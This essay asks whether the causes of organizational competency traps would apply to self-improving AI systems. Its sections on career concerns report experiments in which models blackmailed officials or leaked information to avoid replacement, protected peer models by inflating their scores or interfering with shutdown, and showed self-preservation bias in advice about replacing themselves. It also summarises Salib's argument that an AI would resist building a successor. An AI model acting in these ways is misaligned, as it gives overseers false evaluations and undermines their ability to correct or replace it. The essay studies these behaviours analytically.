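# Which causes of organizational competency traps would carry over to AI systems

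## What is a competency trap, and how is it used against an intelligence explosion?

A competency trap occurs when good results with an inferior method lead to more practice with it, so a better method never gets enough practice to show that it is better. The idea comes from research on organizations, where it helps explain why a successful firm can keep refining what it already does well until a rival overtakes it with a different approach. An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still.

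Skeptics of an intelligence explosion point to firms. A large firm is a group of people and computers that can do things no single person can, and it spends part of its effort on getting better at them. Firms have been improving themselves for a long time, but none has set off an intelligence explosion, and many slow down as they grow. Whether that record is relevant to AI depends on why firms slow down, and the competency trap is one proposed explanation.

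### How the trap works

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a research review, starts from the observation that organizations act mostly by routine. Routines include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, as well as the beliefs that hold these together. An organization becomes more likely to reuse a routine that meets a target and less likely to reuse one that misses. On this simple picture, an organization should drift toward whatever works best.

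The picture leaves out that an organization gets better at the routines it chooses while it is still learning which to choose. Levitt and March give the example of a firm choosing between two software systems. Its staff become skilled on the system they use, so when the firm compares the two, the result reflects both the quality of the software and the staff's current skill with each.

Practice can make a large difference. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe falls as more are built, roughly by the formula Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, Cₙ that of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, every doubling of the total cuts the cost by about a fifth. Suppose a maker has built a thousand airframes by an old method and ten by a new one, and both methods follow this curve. For the new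 method to look as cheap today, its first airframe must have cost less than a quarter as much as the old method's first.

The trap closes in four steps, and then repeats from the second:

1. Two procedures compete, and the inferior one gives better results early on, perhaps only because the organization met it first.
2. The organization uses that procedure more.
3. Use improves skill, so the procedure succeeds more often than before.
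4. The better procedure gets no practice, its results stay poor, and each new comparison favours the familiar procedure by a wider margin.

If the familiar procedure also has the higher potential, sticking with it is ordinary specialization and benefits the organization. The harm comes when an alternative has more potential, and Levitt and March name some circumstances that make this harm more likely. One is a technology that improves in stages, because an organization that masters an early version meets each later one with its skills still tied to the version before. Another is a modest gap in potential, since they doubt that an old routine will survive against a far better one. An organization also runs a greater risk if it settles quickly on whichever routine looks best, though mastering new routines quickly reduces the risk. They extend the idea to whole industries and societies, and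 mention the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine in cars as familiar cases without arguing for either.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a learner can use one of two methods, A or B, in each round. A yields 5 at first and 6 with practice. B yields 3 at first and 10 after twenty uses. The learner tries each method once, then always picks whichever gave the better result the last time it was used. It picks A, because 5 is more than 3. A's result climbs to 6, while B's last result stays at 3 because the learner no longer uses B. The learner keeps getting 6 a round and never finds out that B could yield 10.

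A more patient learner can fail in the same way. Suppose B improves by 0.35 with each use. Its fifth use then yields 4.40 and its ninth yields 5.80, so someone who ran a fair trial of nine uses would still conclude that A is better. B overtakes A only on the tenth use, at 6.15. Compared with always using A, which yields 6 each time, a learner that persisted with B would give up 14.4 over the first nine rounds, be ahead overall by the nineteenth, and gain 4 every round from the twenty-first. The loss depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If B stayed at 3 until the skill came together after twenty uses, the learner would give up 60 before finding out that B was better.

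Staying with A is right for a learner with only fifteen rounds left, even if it knows B's curve exactly. Usually nobody knows the curve, and many unfamiliar methods that yield 3 at first keep yielding 3, so a learner that gave each of them twenty rounds would do badly. The example is a trap because trying B was worthwhile, but the learner's rule gave it no reason to try.

Real firms have more information than this learner. They can read about a rival's results with B or hire someone who has used it, which may be why Levitt and March expect large differences in potential to break the pattern. The example also fits their remark about learning speed. If B reached 10 after three uses, its third use would already yield 7.67, so even a short trial would reveal its potential.

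Researchers call the two activities in this example exploitation (using and refining known methods) and exploration (trying unknown ones). Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that organizations tend to overinvest in exploitation because learning works best close to current experience. Such learning improves an organization's results now, but it often weakens both the incentive to try a new technology and the competence to use it. They argue that such learners tend to overlook the distant future, distant places and failures. Method B's reward lies in the distant future. They advise organizations to keep trying to learn better but to expect somewhat less from learning.

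A related idea is the innovator's dilemma, Clayton Christensen's claim that firms already established in a market lose to a new technology because they serve their best customers well. This could happen even to a firm that knew how good the technology would become.

### The argument from firms

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, made the argument in 2010, and Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam started from the claim that greater-than-human intelligences already exist, in the form of people who collaborate, often electronically, with the help of software and large stores of knowledge. His main example was the chip maker Intel, which uses computers to design processors. Better processors make those computers faster, which allows finer simulations and lets design software do more of the work on the next processor. Yet neither Intel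 nor Google had runaway growth, and Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers had slowed in percentage terms. Naam concluded that positive feedback is powerful but that negative feedback also sets in and slows growth. He wrote of corporations that "not one has achieved transcendence" in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a later restatement of the argument.

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for deep learning, extended the argument beyond firms in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that self-improving systems are already all around us: better robots manufacture better robots, a larger empire has more soldiers with which to expand, and a richer investor has more to invest. In each case, he wrote, another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or opponents react, so progress is linear or follows an S-shaped curve that levels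 off. He considered science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI and judged its progress to be linear. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes and answers these passages in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous.

Put as premises, the skeptical argument runs like this:

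1. Firms, counted together with their computers and records, are intelligences that outperform any single person.
2. Firms use this intelligence to improve their own abilities.
3. No firm has exploded, and growth in firms holds steady or slows.
4. AI systems that improve AI are in the same position as firms in the respects that govern growth.
5. So AI that improves AI should be expected to bring growth without an explosion.

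*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether firms are intelligences at all. It argues that organizations pursue preferences and have a great deal of power to achieve them, and that many can enhance their own cognition by buying computers and funding AI research. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, that no organization beats even the median person at everything, and that organizations consist of people whose brains must fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post answers that one should judge an organization only by the skills its goals require, and that many organizations already own warehouses of computers. The answer about warehouses is good. The answer about skills concedes an important point, since Good's reasoning depended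 on a machine that surpasses people at everything and therefore at designing machines. But Intel does surpass any single person at designing processors, which is the skill that matters in Naam's example.

The post uses the analogy to suggest that if organizations are already superhuman and self-enhancing, the ones to worry about are those whose motives are unlike human motives. The point about slowing growth came from a commenter, who called organizations "highly disanalogous" to AIs and subject to severe diminishing returns. Someone replied that organizations rule the world anyway.

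The second premise leaves open a question of degree. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a reply to people who say that chip design is already recursive, Yudkowsky asks how long the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He then asks how much faster those engineers would work if they were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, with none of 2018's knowledge. Yudkowsky admits that he can't answer because he has never worked at Intel, but the answers would show how much of Intel's progress depends on its own product. If that share is small, both believers and skeptics would have predicted no intelligence explosion at Intel, so its absence is weak evidence about a system with a stronger feedback loop.

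The third premise conflates several kinds of growth. In an explosion, the proportional growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In Naam's later account, the doubling time of Intel's chips stayed roughly constant, which is exponential growth, while Google's growth rate fell. Chollet's straight line also means a falling rate, and Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world economic output refutes linear growth on almost any timescale. The skeptical argument can survive that reply because premise 3 requires only that growth not be explosive, and steady exponential growth is not. Naam's figures for Google have a different weakness. Revenue, employees and servers measure a firm's size, but a firm could become cleverer every year in a market that had stopped growing. Vinding adds that even the largest technology companies are small parts of a world economy on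 which they depend entirely, so the question about intelligence becomes whether that economy can grow explosively. He grants that its growth rate has risen sharply in the past.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI is in the same position as a firm. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's view that recent science has not sped up. He attributes this to human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", and says he would not expect the same within a single unified agent. He also notes that every new person has to learn everything from the beginning, while software's knowledge can be copied. If he is right, the record of firms mostly reflects human failings.

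A participant in a LessWrong discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* pointed out that the usual arguments for an intelligence explosion never mention being software. They are about an intelligence that can improve itself, and that description fits organizations too. Someone who expects AI to explode but not Wal-Mart therefore needs to explain the difference. The participant did not think such reasons would be hard to find, which seems right, but a reason may not address competency traps. For instance, copying explains why an AI could train its staff faster than Intel can, but not whether it would give method B its twenty rounds.

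Since 2026 the argument has been able to draw on AI development as well as firms. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates from current data that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents a model in which software progress can outpace diminishing returns, so that AI able to automate its own development might produce dramatically better systems within months, even on a fixed stock of computers. There is now also a measurement from inside an AI company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026)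 quotes this finding and the complaints about it, which concern heavy redactions and the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The doubling could be a one-time increase or the start of continuing acceleration, and which it is would depend on the reasons improvement tends to stall.

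### Where the trap comes in

Naam's version of the skeptical argument refers to negative feedback in general. Firms slow down because markets fill up, competitors copy good ideas, coordination gets harder as staff numbers grow, and research may yield less per hour. The competency trap is another reason. It supports the skeptic's case only if it accounts for a fair share of the slowing in firms and its causes would also be present in AI systems, either of which could be false.

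*Lossy self-improvement* lists three assumptions behind an intelligence explosion: models can go on improving themselves in a closed loop, each improvement is larger than the last, and no friction turns the exponential into the early part of an S-curve. A competency trap is a form of friction that is hard to notice from inside. Yudkowsky answers Chollet's point about bottlenecks by saying that smart agents deliberately look for ways around them and often succeed. That is a fair reply about a shortage of chips or electricity, which anyone can see. The learner in the example sees no bottleneck to get around, because its results are good and rising slightly, and the only evidence against method A is a result that it never collected.

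The skeptic's argument has a complication too. When a firm falls into a competency trap and a rival overtakes it with a better method, the industry keeps improving. Traps that catch one firm at a time are therefore compatible with steady or even accelerating progress overall, and Intel's decline, if it came, would not by itself slow the improvement of chips. To slow AI as a whole, a trap would have to catch either every serious developer at once, as Levitt and March think can happen to an entire industry or society, or the particular system whose runaway improvement people fear. The distinction matters because the classic story of an explosion is about one system pulling ahead of everyone else, and no rival could continue the progress if that system got stuck.

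### What "AI system" can mean

People who argue about whether AI resembles a firm often have different AI systems in mind, and a cause of competency traps may be present in one but missing from another.

The narrowest AI system to consider is one running agent with its memory. The agent is a trained model, whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers called weights, and its memory is the notes, code and tools it has accumulated while working. In many such agents the weights stay fixed during use, so what the agent gains from practice accumulates in its memory. If such an agent has written forty helper scripts for one database program, it has a reason to keep choosing that program, and each new script strengthens that reason.

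A line of successive models could fall into a competency trap even if no single model lasted long enough to acquire a habit. Each model helps to build the next, and Forethought lists early examples of AI contributing to this work, including better optimization algorithms for training, a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and code for new systems. Most of the practice accumulated in such a line lies outside any one model, in training recipes, data sets and software that engineers have tuned around a particular design. If a rival design needed five years of the same kind of tuning before it beat the current one, the line could get stuck with the current design.

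Many copies or versions of an AI agent can also work at the same time. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from the experiments available so far that additional agents mainly add speed and that their gains on harder problems diminish very quickly, though he would like more data. An observation by Levinthal and March about firms may apply here. When several interacting departments learn at once in noisy conditions, learning is difficult because no department can easily separate the effects of its own changes from those of the others. Firms deal with this by holding some parts still while others adjust. A large population of agents might have to do the same, and the parts held still would not explore.

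The broadest sense is an AI-run firm, a hypothetical company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. It would still have customers, owners, contracts and equipment. It is the closest of these senses to Intel, so it is the one where the skeptic's analogy is most likely to hold. Yudkowsky's remark about bureaucracies concerns a single unified agent, so someone could accept it in full and still expect an AI-run firm to have trouble with its old customers.

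### Copies, resets and the test for each cause

Software allows operations that a firm cannot perform on itself. Forking copies an AI system (its weights, memory and code), and the copy then develops separately. Resetting returns a system, or part of it, to an earlier or fresh state. Running parallel variants means trying several different versions at the same time and keeping the best.

In the two-method example, suppose the learner is forked and the copy has to use B for twenty rounds. On the next round, the copy gets 10 and the original gets 6. But if the copy stops after nine rounds, its last result is 5.80, which looks like a failure. Whether forking helps therefore depends largely on the selection signal, the measure used to judge which variant is better, and on when someone checks it. A reset can have no effect, because a learner that returns to its starting state with the same rule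 will try each method once, get 5 from A and 3 from B, and pick A again.

Before asking what copying could cure, we need to know which causes of the trap an AI system would have. For each cause, we can ask whether it would remain if software replaced every person in the organization while the customers, owners, machinery, stored records and laws stayed the same. If the cause would disappear, it is human-specific, meaning that it depends on traits of people, such as ambition or having a single career. Otherwise it is structural and would affect any learner or owner in the same position. For example, the cause is human-specific when a division head blocks a new product because her promotion depends on the old one. The learner that saw 3 on its first try of method B is a structural case, because nothing in that example depends on the learner being human.

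Research on organizations gives some reason to expect structural causes. Levitt and March report that routines are independent of the individuals who carry them out and can survive considerable turnover. They also report that most studies of learning curves find a larger effect from an organization's cumulative output than from the growing experience of individual workers. So a good part of what a firm knows, and presumably part of what traps it, is not held by any particular employee. But this evidence does not fully meet the test, because turnover replaces people with other people. A trait that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting to keep a job, would survive any amount of turnover and could still vanish when software replaced the people. Software might also have such a trait if its designers trained it to behave as people do or rewarded it as firms reward managers.

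## Would AI systems have careers to protect and politics to play?

Employees who want to keep their jobs can hold back a better method in two ways. A manager may avoid an unfamiliar project because a failure would damage her reputation, and staff may spend their time trying to sway decisions about budgets and jobs. Economists have modelled both behaviours without assuming that anyone is foolish or lazy, so making everyone cleverer would not remove the problem. Whether it would carry over to AI depends on whether software would have anything like a reputation or a job to protect.

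### Managers who avoid the better project

*Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) showed that most managers may turn down an innovation even if it has a better chance than the industry standard of reaching any given level of profit. In its model, managers care about their reputations and know more about their own ability than the people who judge them. Those people compare managers with one another, because much of the luck that affects one firm using the standard method also affects the others. Pay drops abruptly when performance is low, as it does when a firm fires a manager.

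If every firm using the standard method has a bad year, an employer can see that the manager was not to blame. A manager who is alone in using a new method has no such excuse. Suppose the result of a standard project is the manager's ability plus luck, and the luck has a standard deviation of 20. The new project is just as risky but yields 10 more on average. With the standard project, the employer can look at other firms and remove most of the luck, which leaves an error of 5 in its estimate of the manager's ability. With the new project, it can subtract the expected 10 but none of the luck, so the error stays at 20. The employer dismisses anyone whose estimated ability is below 40. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chances of dismissal are:

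| Manager's true ability | Standard project | New project |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 69% |
| 50 | 2% | 31% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.1% |

The manager with an ability of 50 has good reason to choose the worse project. The weakest manager gains from the confusion, and the strongest is safe either way. This fits Zwiebel's finding that managers of very high or very low ability are more likely to innovate than average ones, though the example leaves out what an employer might infer from the choice itself.

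Stratton (2026), in *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance*, reaches a similar result from different assumptions. In his model, a manager's current employer can see how well she performs, but courts and other employers cannot. Her pay rises a little after a surprisingly good result and falls a lot after a surprisingly bad one. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn the firm 10 or lose it 6, and her pay would rise by 1 or fall by 3. The firm expects to gain 2 and she expects to lose 1, so she avoids the project even if she doesn't dislike risk.

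Both models describe behavior that makes the competency trap worse. In the earlier example of two methods, a manager who knew B's curve exactly could still choose A, because B would put nine poor results on her record before it overtook A, and she might not be in the job by then.

### Staff who lobby

Whoever allocates a budget usually has to rely on information from people whose jobs depend on that budget. Those people have a reason to spend time on presentations, alliances and selective reports. Economists call the resulting losses influence costs.

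A small contest model shows how this could favour an old method. An established division and a new one compete for a budget. Winning is worth 100 to the staff of the established division, which has many jobs at stake, and 25 to the staff of the new one. Each division's chance of winning equals its share of the total lobbying effort. If each chooses the effort that serves it best given what the other does, the established division puts in 16 and the new one puts in 4. The firm loses 20 in wasted effort, and the established division wins four times out of five. The quality of the new division's method affects this result only if its staff expect to share in the gains.

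A firm can reduce wasteful lobbying by fixing budgets in advance or promoting people by seniority, which leaves less to lobby for. But a fixed budget also doesn't change when someone honestly reports a better method.

### What an AI would need

Neither model requires its managers or staff to be human. For both to apply, an AI would need:

- a lasting identity, so that today's result affects how someone treats the AI later. An agent that loses its memory after each task has no record to protect, although the model it runs on does, because developers compare models and retire some of them.
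- a stake in the outcome, meaning that its behaviour tends to preserve itself, its budget or its position beyond what its task requires.
- influence over the decision. An AI that writes evaluations or recommends which system to keep has some influence, and one that only translates documents has almost none.

Zwiebel's mechanism also requires that evaluators cannot separate luck from ability. A developer can give a model the same short task hundreds of times and average out the luck. That is much harder for a decision whose outcome takes a year and a lot of computing to see.

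### The claim that an AI-run firm would have no such problem

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for another person has different interests. Career concerns and lobbying are examples. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who developed his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, claims that an AI-run firm would have no such problem among its staff. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In his example, every copy would work only for Google's profit and have the judgment to see what matters most.

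Patel gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work. He concedes in a footnote that the problem would get worse between the AI executives, who would know everything about the firm, and outside shareholders, who would know no more than they do now.

Shareholders who know almost nothing have to judge the AI executive by comparing it with other firms, as the employers in Zwiebel's model do. If they could replace it, and if it tried to avoid being replaced, it would have the same reason as a human manager to stay with the industry's standard method. The copies below it would not resist, since they would share its goals. Patel's argument rules out quarrels inside the firm by assuming that the copies want what Google wants, so it does not cover the case where the original wants something else.

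### Salib's argument that an AI might not build its successor

The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand because, he argues, a system that can pursue goals through complex plans will act as if it had such states.

Salib argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor that humans are usually said to have to fear AI. The successor may have different goals from its maker, almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that its goals will match. Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve this, because systems often learn a goal that merely accompanied reward during training. In one experiment he cites, an AI learned to collect keys and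 open chests where keys were scarce. When moved to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including the useless ones.

Suppose that training rewards an AI for making paper clips and it comes to value bending metal. It then trains a better system with the same reward, and that system discovers casting and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as a failure that competes for metal. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each wanted to maximize the metal it bends itself.

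According to Salib, what happens next depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk, and align a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognizing the risk is easiest and alignment hardest, so he expects progress to level off near human ability for a time, at least if AIs get to decide.

From the outside, such a pause would look much like a competency trap. An AI that declined to train a successor could still make its hardware faster, which Salib regards as relatively low-risk, so it would keep refining its present design without trying another. But the two-method learner ignores B because it does not know how good B could become, whereas Salib's AI would avoid training a successor because it expected the successor to be powerful.

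The opposite view is more common among people who worry about AI. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that greater ability is useful, but argues that it may end up serving the successor's goals rather than the original AI's. This objection does not hold if the AI can align its successor, and Salib acknowledges that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

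The argument also requires an AI with its own goals and the power to refuse. Since Salib wrote, developers have used models to help build later ones, so any reluctance in those models has not been strong enough to stop the work. That is weak evidence about more independent systems, because people still decide whether to train the next model.

### Experiments on replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies where harmful conduct was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. According to the company's summary, quoted on Willison's weblog, models from every developer at least sometimes did things such as blackmailing officials or leaking information to competitors. The highest blackmail rate that Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives for the company's own models is 96%, for Claude Opus 4.

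Critics objected that these scenarios were contrived. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (*Fortune*), reports a Google DeepMind study which found that the earlier results came largely from prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the rate of scheming for self-preservation fell almost to zero. In Elstner's summary of what appears to be the same study, the researchers varied the model, its instructions and its surroundings in four realistic settings. Under ordinary conditions, only one model schemed, in 3% of runs in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage independence and pursuit of goals could produce high rates, but wording taken from real products rarely did. These results are a good reason not to treat the 96% figure as a forecast of what models do at work.

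Self-preservation bias can also appear in ordinary advice. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) gave 23 models a routine decision about whether to replace one AI system with another that had better average test scores. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The study measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the one in use, but installing the new one when it was the replacement. A model that gave the same advice in both roles would score zero.

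Across 1,000 cases, 13 of the 23 models reversed themselves more than 40% of the time. The rate was 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When playing the system in use, models often invented switching costs that they dismissed as negligible in the other role. Reversals were most common when the new system was ahead by less than two percentage points, and Levitt and March expect competency traps in similar conditions. Neutral advisers also tended to keep the old system when the gain was small, so some reluctance to switch is ordinary caution, but reversing when the role changes shows bias.

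These results don't establish that the models had a stake. A model told that it is the system in use may simply play the part, as a salesman would. When the researchers told one model to put the company's interests above its own, its rate fell from 76.6% to 48.3%. The motive would hardly matter to a firm that relied on the advice, though. People in competing divisions lobby because they gain from winning, but a model that argues for whichever system it represents would distort the decision in the same way with nothing to gain.

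### Experiments on protecting other models

Kahn also describes experiments in which researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven models the job of evaluating another model or managing its files at a fictional company. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers did not tell the models to prevent this, and Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. All seven models sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its scores or interfering with the shutdown. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash protected the other model in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together. Gemini 3 Pro also acted to prevent its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it did not.

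Inflated scores matter for competency traps because a developer that uses models to grade other models relies on those grades to choose between them. If the graders inflate the scores of systems they have worked with, an established system has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, supports the general pattern but not the size of the effects. In most scenarios, models again protected colleagues more when they had worked well together. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model. The 99.7% therefore deserves little weight. The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee facing dismissal, and the four models tested protected the person about as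 much. This makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to harm whoever is under review would fit better, though nobody has established the cause. In either case, a lenient reviewer is a poor judge of which method to keep.

### Can training remove the problem?

The large differences between models suggest that much of this behaviour depends on training. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in its 2025 test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company found the problem when it first assessed a family of models for harmful tendencies during training. A firm cannot remove people's ambition in this way, so training would be a real difference between an AI-run firm and a human one.

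It is less certain how far this improvement extends. Anthropic found that training on situations very similar to the test cut the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, worked better even though this material looked nothing like the tests. In a later post, Anthropic reports other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records. Haiku 4.5, which had a perfect score on the blackmail test, openly refused tasks in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments that would have led to another model's shutdown, calling them unethical.

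Training can also overcorrect. When Migliarini and colleagues used models' real names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. A firm run by such advisers would not cling to old methods, but it might give up a good one for a worse one. Migliarini and colleagues warn against training models to score lower on the study's measure of bias, since this could hide the behaviour without removing its cause.

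### Would copies have anything to fight over?

Patel's copies would have less reason for politics than human managers do. The staff in the contest between divisions lobby because winning is worth 100 to one group and 25 to the other. If both groups cared only about the firm's total profit, neither would gain by winning with the worse method, and both would do best to report what they knew and spend nothing on lobbying.

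Salib doubts that copies would share goals in this way. Training usually rewards a system for what that system does, so he expects it to learn goals that refer to itself. This is plausible for a system rewarded for the number of paper clips it makes. It is less clear for a language model trained to help whoever is using it, because the model's goal might refer to the user or the employer instead.

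The experiments offer some support for the idea that closely related systems fight less. When Migliarini and colleagues described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the model in use (the same model with some further training), the rate of reversals fell by 8.7 percentage points in one version of a Qwen model and by 16.5 in another. When real model names were used, Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude's published scores were also better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A company whose AI advisers all favoured their own line of models would have little infighting, but it could still fall into a competency trap, because it would readily adopt the next version of its present design and be slow to accept a better design from elsewhere.

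### What follows for AI companies

An AI with no stake of its own would have no career to protect and no reason to lobby. Given B's full curve and enough rounds, it would choose B and accept nine poor results. Without that information, it could still get stuck with A, as the simple learner did. Its owners could also recreate the effect of career concerns by how they select agents. If a developer retired every agent that had a poor quarter, most of the remaining agents would be ones that had avoided projects like B, even if none of them had any tendency to avoid retirement. The motive is therefore specific to humans, but owners who judge too early would produce the same conservatism in any kind of staff.

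If an AI had acquired a stake, through training or otherwise, career concerns and internal politics could affect it as they do people. Shared goals among copies would then make the problem worse for the owners. Human managers who want to protect an old product face colleagues who would gain from the new one, and some of those colleagues will tell the board. A firm staffed by copies of one executive might have nobody inside with a reason to report that the executive was wrong.

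Laboratories still staffed by people already have both career concerns and internal politics. To the extent that they train models by similar methods, a research director whose model disappoints can point to her rivals' disappointments, but if she has bet on an unusual design, she has to explain the failure alone. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, suggest that very capable AI could make opportunism a smaller concern in transactions, but that theories of internal politics might apply even more as people and machines work together. They offer this as a question for research and have no data on it. For example, an AI might give its director an honest comparison of two designs, but she would still decide whether the board sees it.

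## Is scarce managerial attention only a human limit?

A manager with no stake in the current method can still leave a better one untried because she never hears about it. In attention-based accounts of the firm, what a firm does depends on what its decision-makers notice, and they notice only a small part of what goes on. One person can read only so much, reports lose information as they rise through a hierarchy, and managers interpret new facts through old beliefs.

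The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have a limited capacity to process information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) apply his point to firms in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, arguing that no human brain could consider everything relevant about a medium-sized business, even if all of it could reach one central person.

Suppose 10,000 employees each write a 500-word page every day. At 250 words a minute, the chief executive would need about 42 eight-hour days to read one day's pages, so the firm uses a hierarchy. Each manager reads ten pages and writes one. After three rounds, the chief executive reads ten pages, a thousandth of the total. Suppose one employee mentions a promising trial of a new method, and each manager has an even chance of leaving it out. The chief executive then has a one in eight chance of reading about it. News about the main product is much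 more likely to get through, because hundreds of employees mention it. A hierarchy can therefore favour the familiar method even if everyone in it is honest.

### A manager that reads everything

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a central AI that directs a firm, sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. A human chief executive cannot directly oversee Google's 200,000 employees, but this AI's attention would depend only on how many chips it ran on. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running it.

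In the example above, suppose a model can take in 750,000 words at once. Seven copies could read all the day's pages and each write a summary for the central model. The news about the trial would then pass through one round of summarizing instead of three, and its chance of reaching the central model would rise from one in eight to one in two. The central model could also go back to the original pages whenever it had a reason to. The one-in-two figure assumes that a copy would notice an odd sentence anywhere in its share of the text as reliably as a manager would in ten pages.

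An AI can read more if its owner uses more computing power. That need for computing power could still contribute to competency traps, because most pages about unfamiliar methods turn out not to be useful. An owner who wants to save computing power therefore has a reason to cut those pages from the AI's reading first.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made another objection to central control in 1945. He argued that much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words, so nobody can gather it in one place and decisions should rest with the person on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn this into a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. If only a manager can know her neighbourhood's tastes, she should own the café and its ovens. She will then work harder to learn those tastes, because the knowledge would earn her something even if she fell out with headquarters.

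AI could change the result by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can own. Central ownership is then sure to be better if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which the value of extra effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of that value a manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever joint direction raises the value of effort by more than 60%, and it may also be better below that. Hayek's shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's analysts can now know more than the shopkeeper by using detailed sales data and machine learning. They predict larger firms with less local autonomy, and find early evidence largely consistent with this.

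But if no shop has stocked a new flavour, headquarters has no sales of it to analyse, however much data it can read. Even with access to all of a firm's records, a central AI would have a lot of information about method A and almost none about method B. Under the old arrangement, a shopkeeper with a hunch could have tried B without asking anyone.

### What teams of agents lose

Patel expects copies to exchange their internal representations directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but today's agents mostly write messages to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of this by comparing a single agent with four team designs on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in total. Every design had the same tools, instructions and average budget of 4,800 tokens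 per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Design | Average turns per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Agents working separately, answers then combined | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Agents debating as peers | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Coordinator directing the others | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator plus some peer discussion | 44.3 | 45.2% |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, where one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every team design did worse than the single agent, with success falling from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the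 recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

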